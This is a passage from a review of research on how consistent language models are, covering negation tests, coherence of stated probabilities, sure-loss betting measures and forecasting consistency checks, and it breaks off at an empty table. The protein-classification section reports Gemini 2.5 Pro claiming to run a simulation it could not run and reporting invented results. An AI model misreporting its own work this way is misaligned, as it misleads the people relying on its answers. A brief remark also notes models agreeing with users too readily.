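Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work on people because humans misunderstand most concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. They conclude that an examiner can pick a small set of questions, which they call a *keystone*, that nobody who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that humans never do, a model could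 pass the keystone without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

In one test, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when asked to edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When asked whether a given text was an example, they scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing, meaning they were wrong on a little over a quarter of the questions.

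It is less clear how many of these errors are contradictions. A model that defines a haiku correctly and then accepts a poem with an eight-syllable middle line may have miscounted the syllables rather than contradicted itself. Some of the psychology questions used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answers counted as correct were behavioural scientists' judgements. Mancoridis and colleagues also did not give the tasks to humans for comparison. They looked at the models' errors and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make them.

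Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models were contradicting themselves or were consistently wrong. Using a method similar to Li and colleagues', they asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed the model its own text in a separate query and asked whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. The rate was only about 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering.

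Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models misapply concepts partly because they hold conflicting versions of them. That is plausible for GPT-4o but doesn't fit R1. R1 nearly always agreed with its own examples, yet on two of the three tasks it misapplied concepts at least as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. It seems instead to make the same mistakes consistently. This suggests that a model can become much more consistent without becoming much better at the task.

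They also tried a more automatic method, in which a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also wrote and graded slightly wrong answers, so that it could not score well by approving everything. The grades differed from the expected ones in about 31% of cases, and even o3-mini's differed in 33%. A model can evidently look almost perfectly consistent in one test of self-agreement and do poorly in another. One possible reason is that an answer with a small deliberate error is harder to judge than a slant rhyme.

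### Results from 2026

Gu and Chen wrote 350 groups of questions, each with one basic question and four logical variations. One basic question is whether the ground is wet, given that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining. One variation restates the rule as "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." In another, the question becomes whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet.

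| Model | Basic question right | All five questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call the last column "consistency". Some of the gap between the columns is arithmetic, because a model has five chances to make a mistake in the last column and only one in the other. A model that got each question right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get all five right in 59% of groups. GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same, but its mistakes were not random. It got both the basic question and the turned-around version right in only 72.4% of cases, compared with 98.7% for the passive voice, so its mistakes came mainly from the logic.

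Negation causes more trouble when a question is open-ended. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026) took questions about facts, logic puzzles and pictures from six existing collections and compared models' answers with their answers to negated versions. In an invented example, a model that answers "Oslo" to "Which city is the capital of Norway?" should not answer "Oslo" to "Which city is not the capital of Norway?" Giving the same answer to both questions is a contradiction even if the first answer is wrong. Depending on the model, only 28.9% to 62.6% of answers changed. The new answers were nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city.

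Gu and Chen's models did much better on negated yes-or-no questions than models do on negated open questions, getting both the original and the negated version right in 92% to 99% of cases. This may be because their questions usually stated the relevant facts, while an open question leads a model toward the answer that normally goes with its words. People also rarely ask for a city that is not the capital of Norway, so a model might answer as if the "not" were a mistake.

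Wu and colleagues measured something closer to stability under rewording, but they left the question alone and put an irrelevant sentence in front of it. For instance, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. GPT-4.1 wrote the extra sentences, which had to be on the same topic as the question without helping or hurting anyone trying to answer it. For each question they collected 30 answers without an extra sentence and 30 with one, and compared the two sets with a measure they call Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3:

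C3 = 1 − ½ × MMD²

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. When answers can only match or differ, and leaving aside a small correction for sampling, its square is simple to calculate:

MMD² = the sum, over all possible answers *a*, of (*p*ₐ − *q*ₐ)²

Here *p*ₐ is how often the model gives answer *a* to the bare question, and *q*ₐ is how often it gives that answer with an extra sentence. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time to the bare question and 60% of the time with an extra sentence. The shares of yes and no answers each differ by 0.3, so MMD² is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and C3 is 0.91. C3 would be 0 for a model that always said yes to the bare question and always said no with an extra sentence.

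C3 does not capture everything that most people would call inconsistency. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would score a perfect 1, because its answers would be equally random with and without the extra sentences. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the chance that an answer to the bare question matches an answer given after an extra sentence. The coin-tossing model would score 0.5 on this measure. The simpler score worked about as well as C3 on a set of short factual questions.

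"Worked" here means telling right answers from wrong ones. For two arithmetic problems, one that a model usually gets right and one that it usually gets wrong, C3 is higher for the first about 92% of the time, on average over 16 models. Repeating each question and checking whether the answers agree identifies the first 86% of the time. The figures are 82% and 79% for short factual questions, but only 60% and 58% for a high-school statistics exam, compared with 50% for guessing.

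Wu and colleagues plotted C3 against release month for 26 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the GPT-5 family. C3 tended to rise, which they take to mean that newer models are "progressively more credible". But the plot uses only the statistics exam, where C3 was worst at identifying right answers and where they found a sizeable cluster of questions that models got wrong in the same way every time. The exam is also several years old, so newer models may be steadier because they saw its questions in training. The trend is decent evidence that answers to familiar exam questions have become steadier, but it doesn't extend to models released in 2026.

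### Why a violation may not be a contradiction

Some statements that seem to negate each other, such as "the lake is warm" and "the lake is cold", can both be false, so a model that says no to both may be right. Even an exact negation can be ambiguous when it is put as a question. If the ground is wet, some English speakers would answer "Is the ground not wet?" with "no", and others would say "yes, it is".

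Wording can also push a model towards an answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that "Is it not correct that ...?" sounds like an invitation to agree, and language models are known to agree with their users too readily. A model that answered yes to both "Is it correct that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?" might be affirming the same claim twice. The study therefore also used "Is it true that ...?" and "Is it false that ...?", which are less leading. Gu and Chen checked the logic of their questions by hand, but they did not test whether people find the questions natural or answer them as expected. One of their hardest questions negates the claim that cats are mammals three times in a single sentence.

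A model can also seem to contradict itself because it lacks information. If it has to say yes or no to a claim it has no information about, it will guess, and separate guesses about the claim and its negation will contradict each other half the time. One remedy is to let the model decline to answer. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) used prompts that told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and included four sample questions, two of them answered "unsure".

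If a model can decline to answer yes or no, testers have to decide how to count the refusals. GPT-5.4 got all five questions right in 86.6% of Gu and Chen's groups, both with and without being set to reason at length first. Longer reasoning raised the figure from 50% to 94% on stacked negations. But it lowered the figure from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", because the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time. With those questions excluded, longer reasoning would have raised the overall score from 85.7% to 97.7%. Saying that an answer can't be determined when it can is a mistake, and saying yes to one version of a question and "cannot be determined" to another is a failure of stability, though a milder one than saying both yes and no.

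*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's answers to a claim and its negation consistent with each other. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had previously answered "unknown", so at least some of what such methods correct is excessive caution.

Random sampling adds violations too. If a model says yes to a question 90% of the time, however the question is worded, two of its answers will differ 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). A rewording test would then show an 18% violation rate even though rewording has no effect on the model. Gu and Chen used temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, which removes most of these violations. Another remedy is to ask the identical question several times and subtract the disagreement among those answers, which is roughly what C3 does.

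### What a contradiction proves

If a model says yes to both a claim and its exact negation, exactly one of those answers is wrong. Counting such contradictions gives a minimum error rate without an answer key. If a model contradicts itself on 200 out of 1,000 pairs of claims and negations, at least 200 of its 2,000 answers are wrong. The true number could be much higher, because a model can also be wrong about both a claim and its negation, and those two answers are consistent with each other.

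The contradiction doesn't show which answer to reject. In one of Mancoridis and colleagues' examples, Claude wrote a question about how two people were related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It answered that they were third cousins, but did not agree with this answer when grading it. The original answer was right, but we have to work out the family tree to know that. Systems such as BeliefBank, which collect a model's answers and change some of them to remove contradictions, must choose automatically which answers to change.

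A contradiction also doesn't show whether the model believes either answer. The model might say yes to both questions because it has no view and is guessing, or because different wordings draw on different fragments of what it learned, as with Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. It might also have a settled view that one of the questions failed to bring out.

Asking every question in a new chat also prevents the model from noticing a conflict, so these tests don't measure how it responds to contradictions, which Cherniak and Minsky cared about. To study this, a tester would have to show the model both of its answers, see whether it retracts one, and then ask reworded versions of the original questions to check whether the correction holds.

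## Tests of the probabilities that models state

A yes-or-no test misses the inconsistency in a model that gives a probability of 0.9 to rain and 0.3 to no rain. A tester who asks for the probabilities can see that they add up to more than 1, and by how much. She still doesn't need an answer key, so she can also ask about events that haven't happened yet.

### Betting against a model's stock forecasts

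Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast stock returns, treated the answers as betting prices, and calculated how much guaranteed profit a bettor could make. Andrews had proposed this use of Dutch books shortly before, in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). The models ranged from small open ones to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks on each day, for a total of 100 cases. In each case, the model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and had to forecast the next day's return. They measured returns in standard deviations, which reflect how much the stock usually moves in a day, and divided them into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1". They asked the model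 for the probability of each event in a new session, as if each question came from a different user.

A linear program, which is a standard method for finding the best choice under simple limits, then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave these probabilities:

- 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0
- 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1
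- 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1

The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor may trade one ticket in total, so he buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for a total of 0.2611, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in the wide range, one of his two purchases pays exactly what he owes on the sale. If it lands outside, no ticket pays, so he keeps the difference of 0.0111 in either case.

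The average sure loss ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A model that gave rain and no rain a probability of 0.502 each would have a sure loss of 0.002, and one that gave them 0.699 each would have a sure loss of 0.199. Rounding cannot explain even the lowest score, because the models answered to four decimal places, and rounding to that precision can produce a sure loss of at most 0.00005.

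Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B questions that linked two stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply on the same day. Adding these questions raised the sure loss by about 0.0024, which is more than the model's whole score on the basic test. Because extra questions can never lower the score, they also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight questions, four of which asked about the four ranges for stock A. In the "linked" sets, the other four split one of those ranges according to where stock B would land, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. The "dispersed" sets had no such constraint. The sure loss was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and the difference was about 0.002 in a similar comparison across two days.

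The model's worse score on the linked sets doesn't show that it reasons worse about linked events. A forecaster who made equally large random errors on every question would also tend to score worse on those sets, because they include one more sum that her errors could make wrong.

### How the prompt changes the score

Andrews and Sarkar then kept the 14 basic questions and changed how they put them to GPT-OSS-120B:

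| Change | Effect on the sure loss |
|---|---|
| Tell the model how often past returns fell in each range | Fell |
| Tell it to count these itself, then use its judgement | Rose a lot |
| Name the company | Rose a little |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Rose a lot |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Fell |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Rose |
| Ask all 14 questions together | Fell almost to zero |

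The first two results are surprising together, because the counts should be the same whether the model does the counting or is given the figures. Perhaps the model counted or adjusted slightly differently in each session, whereas with the supplied figures every session started from the same numbers.

Andrews and Sarkar also tested irrelevant remarks by adding one of seven notes from the person asking for the forecast. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Incoherence increased most, by up to about tenfold, with a note expressing optimism about the stock and with the note "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Even if an investor's optimism is evidence about the stock, the same note accompanied all 14 questions, so the forecasts should still have been consistent with each other. The gut feeling may have had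 such a large effect because it pulled the probabilities of an event and its opposite towards the same number.

Averaging up to five answers to each question reduced the model's incoherence only slightly, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Most of this model's incoherence is therefore not random variation.

All these experiments used the most coherent of the 15 models, and ten times its score of 0.002 is still only about a tenth of Mistral's score. Nobody has checked whether the prompt affects the other models in the same way, or whether the ranking of the 15 would stay the same with a different prompt.

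### Ten questions about one label

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text. Other software can act on the probability directly, for example by flagging a claim that is likely enough to be unsupported. If Jev gave both a claim and its negation a probability above one half, the software's action would depend on how its designer had phrased the question.

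Li and colleagues used 160 items, of which 100 were pairs of sentences and 60 were questions about medical research. In one pair, the first sentence said that routine screening for substance abuse would require emergency staff to see it as part of their role, and the second said that screening does nothing to prevent substance abuse. Each pair has exactly one of three labels, depending on whether the second sentence follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked the model whether that label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. After these nine questions, a tenth asked the model to choose among all three labels.

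They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They measured its probabilities in two ways, by reading the probability it computed for "yes" as the first token of its answer and by asking it to write a probability down. The table shows how well the answers to "the label is X" and "the label is not X" fitted together:

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
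|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |

A test that counted probabilities above 0.5 as "yes" and those below 0.5 as "no" would have found Jev inconsistent in only 32 of the 480 pairs (7%), but Jev's probabilities were inconsistent by more than 0.1 in 19% of the pairs.

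Jev gives slightly different answers when a question is repeated, so Li and colleagues asked every question twice to find out how much of its measured incoherence of 0.064 was noise. They estimated that a perfectly coherent system with the same variation would have a measured incoherence of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's.

Since exactly one of three labels applies to each item, a coherent model's probabilities for "the label is X" must average one third across the three labels. Jev's averaged 0.38, and this excess of 0.047 accounts for most of the +0.054 in the table. The same excess raised the sum of Jev's probabilities for all three labels, which Li and colleagues found averaged 1.14 and was above 1 for 159 of the 160 items.

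A designer can avoid this by asking Jev to choose among the labels, because the probabilities it returns for a choice always add up to 1. But these differ from its yes-or-no probabilities for the same labels by 0.09 on average, so a cut-off that works for one kind of question may not work for the other. Sending all ten questions in one request did not make Jev more coherent, although asking questions together did make GPT-OSS-120B and the models in Filbry and colleagues' study more coherent. TypeSafe has not published Jev's design, so outsiders cannot say why Jev did not improve.

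Jev gives more extreme answers than Qwen, but that doesn't explain why it looks more coherent. A model that answers 0.01 or 0.99 to everything has little room to miss by much unless it contradicts itself outright, so Li and colleagues compared 253 pairs in which both models had given similar probabilities to "the label is X". Jev missed by 0.028 on those pairs and Qwen's first-token probabilities by 0.257. The comparison covers only one language model, though, and Li and colleagues cite research in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1.

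### When two readings of one model disagree

Qwen's first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to less than 1, while its written probabilities add up to more than 1. For the label "entailment", the first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", a total of 0.53. A tester who used only the first-token probabilities would conclude that Qwen rejects too many statements, while one who used only the written probabilities would conclude that it accepts too many. If Qwen has a belief about the label, at least one of the two measures misrepresents it.

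The written numbers are also crude. About 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. A smaller share of them than of Jev's were off by more than 0.1, but those errors tended to be large.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show that crude numbers can even make a model look coherent. They used questions that take two steps to answer, such as this invented example: "Who designed the opera house in the capital of Norway?" Anyone who can answer it should also be able to answer "Who designed the opera house in Oslo?", so a coherent model should never be more confident about the two-step question than about the simpler one. They measured the confidence of a Qwen reasoning model in three ways: a written probability, the probability of the token "True" when the model judged its own answer, and the share of 16 separate answers that agreed with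 one another.

The model's written confidence was higher for the two-step question in only 4.9% of cases, compared with 31% for the share of matching answers. The written numbers did well only because they were nearly always close to 1, and two numbers that are both 1 cannot be in the wrong order. They did badly on a second test, in which Matta and colleagues collected the model's different answers to a single question and asked how confident it was in each. These confidences should have added up to 1, but their sum was off by about 5 on average, as if the model were certain of six incompatible answers. The share of matching answers cannot fail this test, because the shares of different answers always add up to 1.

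Matta and colleagues treat the 31% as a failure of the model. Some of it is probably chance, because 16 answers give only a rough estimate. If the model were equally reliable on both questions, the two-step question would often come out slightly ahead by chance. They acknowledge that a violation could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the method does not measure its beliefs.

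### The choice of questions

Jev's score also depends on the subject. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier audit found that the sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.016 when Jev sorted texts by topic. Another found a difference of 0.045 when Jev judged the quality of answers. Li and colleagues' own figure, measured in the same way, is 0.064, four times the 0.016 for sorting texts.

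Scores from different kinds of test are even harder to compare. Filbry and colleagues used ten scenarios for each of three rules. To test opposites, they compared the probabilities of a claim and its opposite. To test nested claims, such as Russia controlling at least 70% or at least 75% of Donbass, they asked about six events at a time. Six events make 15 pairs, and one pair in the wrong order was enough for a violation, so a model had many more chances to break this rule.

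Their count also ignores the size of a violation, so it gives equal weight to two quite different mistakes about whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. Gemma 4 gave 15% to yes and 80% to no, 5 points short of 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 35% and 88%, 23 points over. Capping the total stake, as Andrews and Sarkar do, gives a sure loss of 0.025 for Gemma and 0.115 for Gemini.

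Li and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy every rule they checked by assigning a probability of one third to "the label is X" and two thirds to "the label is not X" for every item, whatever its content.

### Results for the newest models

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, follow a more demanding rule, the *law of total probability*. Under this law, the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is.

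In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and some are careless, and the model has to judge which kind each one is from its record. By the correct calculation, one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore:

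0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the probability implied by its other answers. A model could pass with every number wrong, as long as the numbers were consistent with each other.

He measured the gap in log-odds, a scale on which the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some of the questions in three wordings. A gap that changes direction between wordings is mostly instability, but one that stays about the same is a real conflict between the model's judgements.

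| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap because Potash calculated it from fewer items and in a way that gives large gaps more weight.)

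The average gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly vary with the wording, so averaging several of them would reduce its gap. Gemini's conflicts mostly remain however the question is worded. These estimates are rough because the persistent gaps were measured on only 57 items. The persistent gaps are clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but uncertain for the other three models.

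More reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned least, though this might reflect other differences between the models. But when Potash compared different wordings of the same question within a single model, the wordings that prompted more reasoning did not lead to more coherent answers either.

All seven models nearly always passed the simpler check that the probabilities of the alternatives add up to 1, which Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed in Filbry and colleagues' study. This may be progress, but the questions differed. Filbry and colleagues asked for forecasts about politics and markets, which require a model to form its own opinion, whereas Potash supplied the relevant evidence with every question. A model that calculates the right answer each time will be coherent even if it never compares its answers. When the prompt stated every probability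 in a simple problem, the average gaps were at most 0.055. They grew to 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the answer depended on a chain of claims. No published test shows whether the newest models are coherent about open questions, where they have no figures to calculate from.

### Revising probabilities as evidence comes in

Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise their beliefs within a single chat. In the first of two experiments, models played Twenty Questions with 40 animals as the answers, and the researchers compared the beliefs the models stated with those calculated from the models' own estimates.

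With reasoning switched off, all five models' stated beliefs moved away from the calculated ones after a few questions. By the end, the models gave the correct animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal player would. Reasoning helped all three models that offered it, and the larger of the two Gemma 4 models stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

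The second experiment used invented proteins. The prompt described several classes of protein, some laboratory tests, and the exact probability of each result for each class, so there was one correct way to revise the probability of each class after a result. The experiment therefore measures whether a model finds the correct answer, rather than whether its stated probabilities are consistent with each other. In one example, the correct probability for the leading class after one result was 0.967. Gemma 4 gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with reasoning.

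In a harder version, the probabilities were too complicated to work out by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed to run a simulation. It had no means of running one, but it described doing so and reported invented results. It gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was about 26%. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and gave the same protein 27%.

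The model knew the right method both times and failed only when it could not carry out the calculation.

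## How consistency relates to calibration and accuracy

A tester can measure a model's coherence immediately, but has to wait for the outcomes to measure its accuracy. More coherent models also tend to make better forecasts, but neither coherence nor calibration guarantees the other.

### Two counterexamples

A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 and a dry day 0.1 every day is coherent, but she is badly calibrated if it rains on only half of the days. Her Brier score is then 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying 0.5.

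The opposite case takes a little more arithmetic. Over 100 days, another forecaster answers two questions each morning:

| Days | Forecast for rain | Forecast for no rain | Days on which it rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 35 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 |

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on two questions and still give inconsistent answers to them. For example, over 100 days, a forecaster might give rain a probability of 0.7 on 50 days and 0.3 on the other 50, while giving no rain 0.5 every day. If it rains on 70% of the days when she says 0.7 and 30% of the days when she says 0.3, half of the 100 days are dry, which matches her 0.5 for no rain. She is perfectly calibrated on both questions, but her two probabilities add up to 1.2 on half of the days and 0.8 on the rest, when they should always add up to 1.

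The forecaster's incoherence shows that she is wasting information. She distinguishes wetter days from drier ones when forecasting rain, but not when forecasting no rain. If she gave no rain a probability of 0.3 on wetter days and 0.7 on drier ones, she would be coherent and still calibrated, and her average Brier score would improve from 0.23 to 0.21.

Moving each pair to the nearest coherent pair is a worse repair. She then gives 0.6 and 0.4 on the first 50 days, and 0.4 and 0.6 on the others. Her average score improves to 0.22, as the accuracy theorem guarantees, but she is no longer calibrated, because the claims to which she now gives 0.6 come true 70% of the time.

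This example works only because her errors cancel out. If a forecaster is calibrated on both questions, her forecasts for rain average to the share of wet days and her forecasts for no rain to the share of dry days, so the two forecasts must sum to 1 on average. If a model's sums average more than 1, a tester can therefore tell, without knowing any outcomes, that the model is miscalibrated on at least one of the two questions. Li and colleagues make this point about Jev, which accepts statements about single labels too readily.

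Calibration also depends on which questions the tester includes, as Matta and colleagues emphasise. Suppose a model is 70% confident in every answer and gets 90% right in chemistry and 50% right in football. It is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of questions from both subjects, but miscalibrated in each subject. Whether two answers contradict each other, however, does not depend on the other questions on the test.

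### What a coherent forecaster expects

Li and colleagues cite a 1982 result by the statistician A. P. Dawid that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. For example, a coherent forecaster who gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 claims must expect 90 of them to be true, because the expected number of true claims is the sum of their probabilities.

But she calculates this expectation from her own probabilities, which may be wrong. The forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0.9 expects 90 wet days in 100, but it rains on only 50 of them.

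Coherence doesn't even require her to learn from this. If she is certain that each day has a 0.9 chance of rain whatever happened on other days, she has no reason to change her forecast after 50 dry days, and can attribute them to extraordinary bad luck. If she had started with some doubt about the 0.9, the same rule for revising beliefs would have moved her towards 0.5. Whether and how quickly a coherent forecaster becomes calibrated depends on her initial beliefs.

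### Judging forecasts before the outcome is known

Nobody can score a forecast about 2028 until 2028. Testers can ask about past events instead, but the model's training text may include the outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's consistency could indicate its accuracy before the outcomes are known.

The researchers collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all about events in the spring and summer of 2024. GPT-4o then wrote logically related questions. The forecasters were eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. The researchers ran them with various prompts, and each forecaster answered every question separately.

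To put different kinds of inconsistency on one scale, Paleka and colleagues used an *arbitrage metric*, which is another measure of guaranteed profit. The bettor trades with a *logarithmic market maker*, who lets him change a price and later pays him according to whether the change made the price more accurate. If he moves a price from 0.6 to 0.5, he receives log(0.5/0.6), a loss, if the event happens, and log(0.5/0.4), a gain, if it doesn't. Against the Oslo model, he moves both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. Exactly one of the two events will happen, so whatever the weather, his profit is:

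log(0.5/0.6) + log(0.5/0.4) = 0.041

This metric penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than Andrews and Sarkar's sure-loss measure does. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite add up to 1.1, and probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs are off by 0.1. The sure loss is 0.05 for both, but the arbitrage metric is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Paleka and colleagues counted any profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. By that standard, o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites from the forecasting sites.

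Another measure, the *frequentist metric*, is based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. It tests whether the inconsistency is larger than chance variation in such simulations would produce.

The table lists their ten checks and, for each one, the correlation between inconsistency, measured by the arbitrage metric, and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

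| Check | What a coherent forecaster must do | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Make A and "not A" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Give two wordings of A the same number | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, give A no more than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | Make A plus B equal "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | Keep "A and B" within the limits that A and B allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
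| Or | Keep "A or B" within the limits that A and B allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | Make "A or B" equal A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | Make A times "B, if A happens" equal "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | Do the same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | Obey the law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues report 40 correlations between consistency checks and accuracy (ten checks, two metrics and two sets of questions). Only one is above 0.9, although they say that some checks reach that level, and the largest of 40 correlations is probably high partly by luck. The negation check is especially unreliable, since its correlation was positive on one set of questions and negative on the other.

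The two conditional checks had high correlations throughout, between 0.69 and 0.92. One possible reason is that a forecaster cannot pass them by being noncommittal. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything passes the checks on negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, but fails the conditional check because her probability of A times her probability of B given A is 0.25, and she gave "A and B" 0.5.

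Later studies also found that accurate models tend to be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar report a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and Brier score in their stock forecasts. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models did very well on two measures of consistency, including one for nested claims such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. Those claims were possible outcomes of a single forecasting question, which may have made them easier to judge consistently than questions asked separately.

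### Whether consistency causes accuracy

If a correlation between consistency and accuracy across models holds for new models, it is enough to rank them, but it doesn't show that consistency makes a model accurate. Larger models with better training may be both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. They compared consistency with the error rate on the college questions of MMLU, a general knowledge exam. That error rate correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions. Consistency correlated somewhat more strongly, so it probably measures something beyond general ability. But the correlations are rough because the study had few forecasters, and several were versions of the same model.

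A correlation across models also doesn't show that any one model's inconsistent forecasts are its inaccurate ones. To learn whether consistency matters in itself, researchers have to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether it becomes more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It took a question, wrote a related one, and asked GPT-4o-mini both. It then replaced the original answer with the price a bettor would set to profit most from any inconsistency between the two answers. If the model gave rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, the program would change the probability of rain to 0.5. It could also apply the correction to its own corrected answers, up to four times.

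Even this did not make the forecasts fully consistent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. A single correction changes the first two answers to about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks that the program corrected, especially negation, and repeating the correction helped. But Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy. They tried only a few versions, all with one small model, so a wider set of corrections might still help.

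Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, returned to the problem with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a continually updated forecasting test, and had another model write related questions for each. Then they compared several ways of correcting the forecasts. A fall in either column of the table is an improvement:

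| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums that should equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
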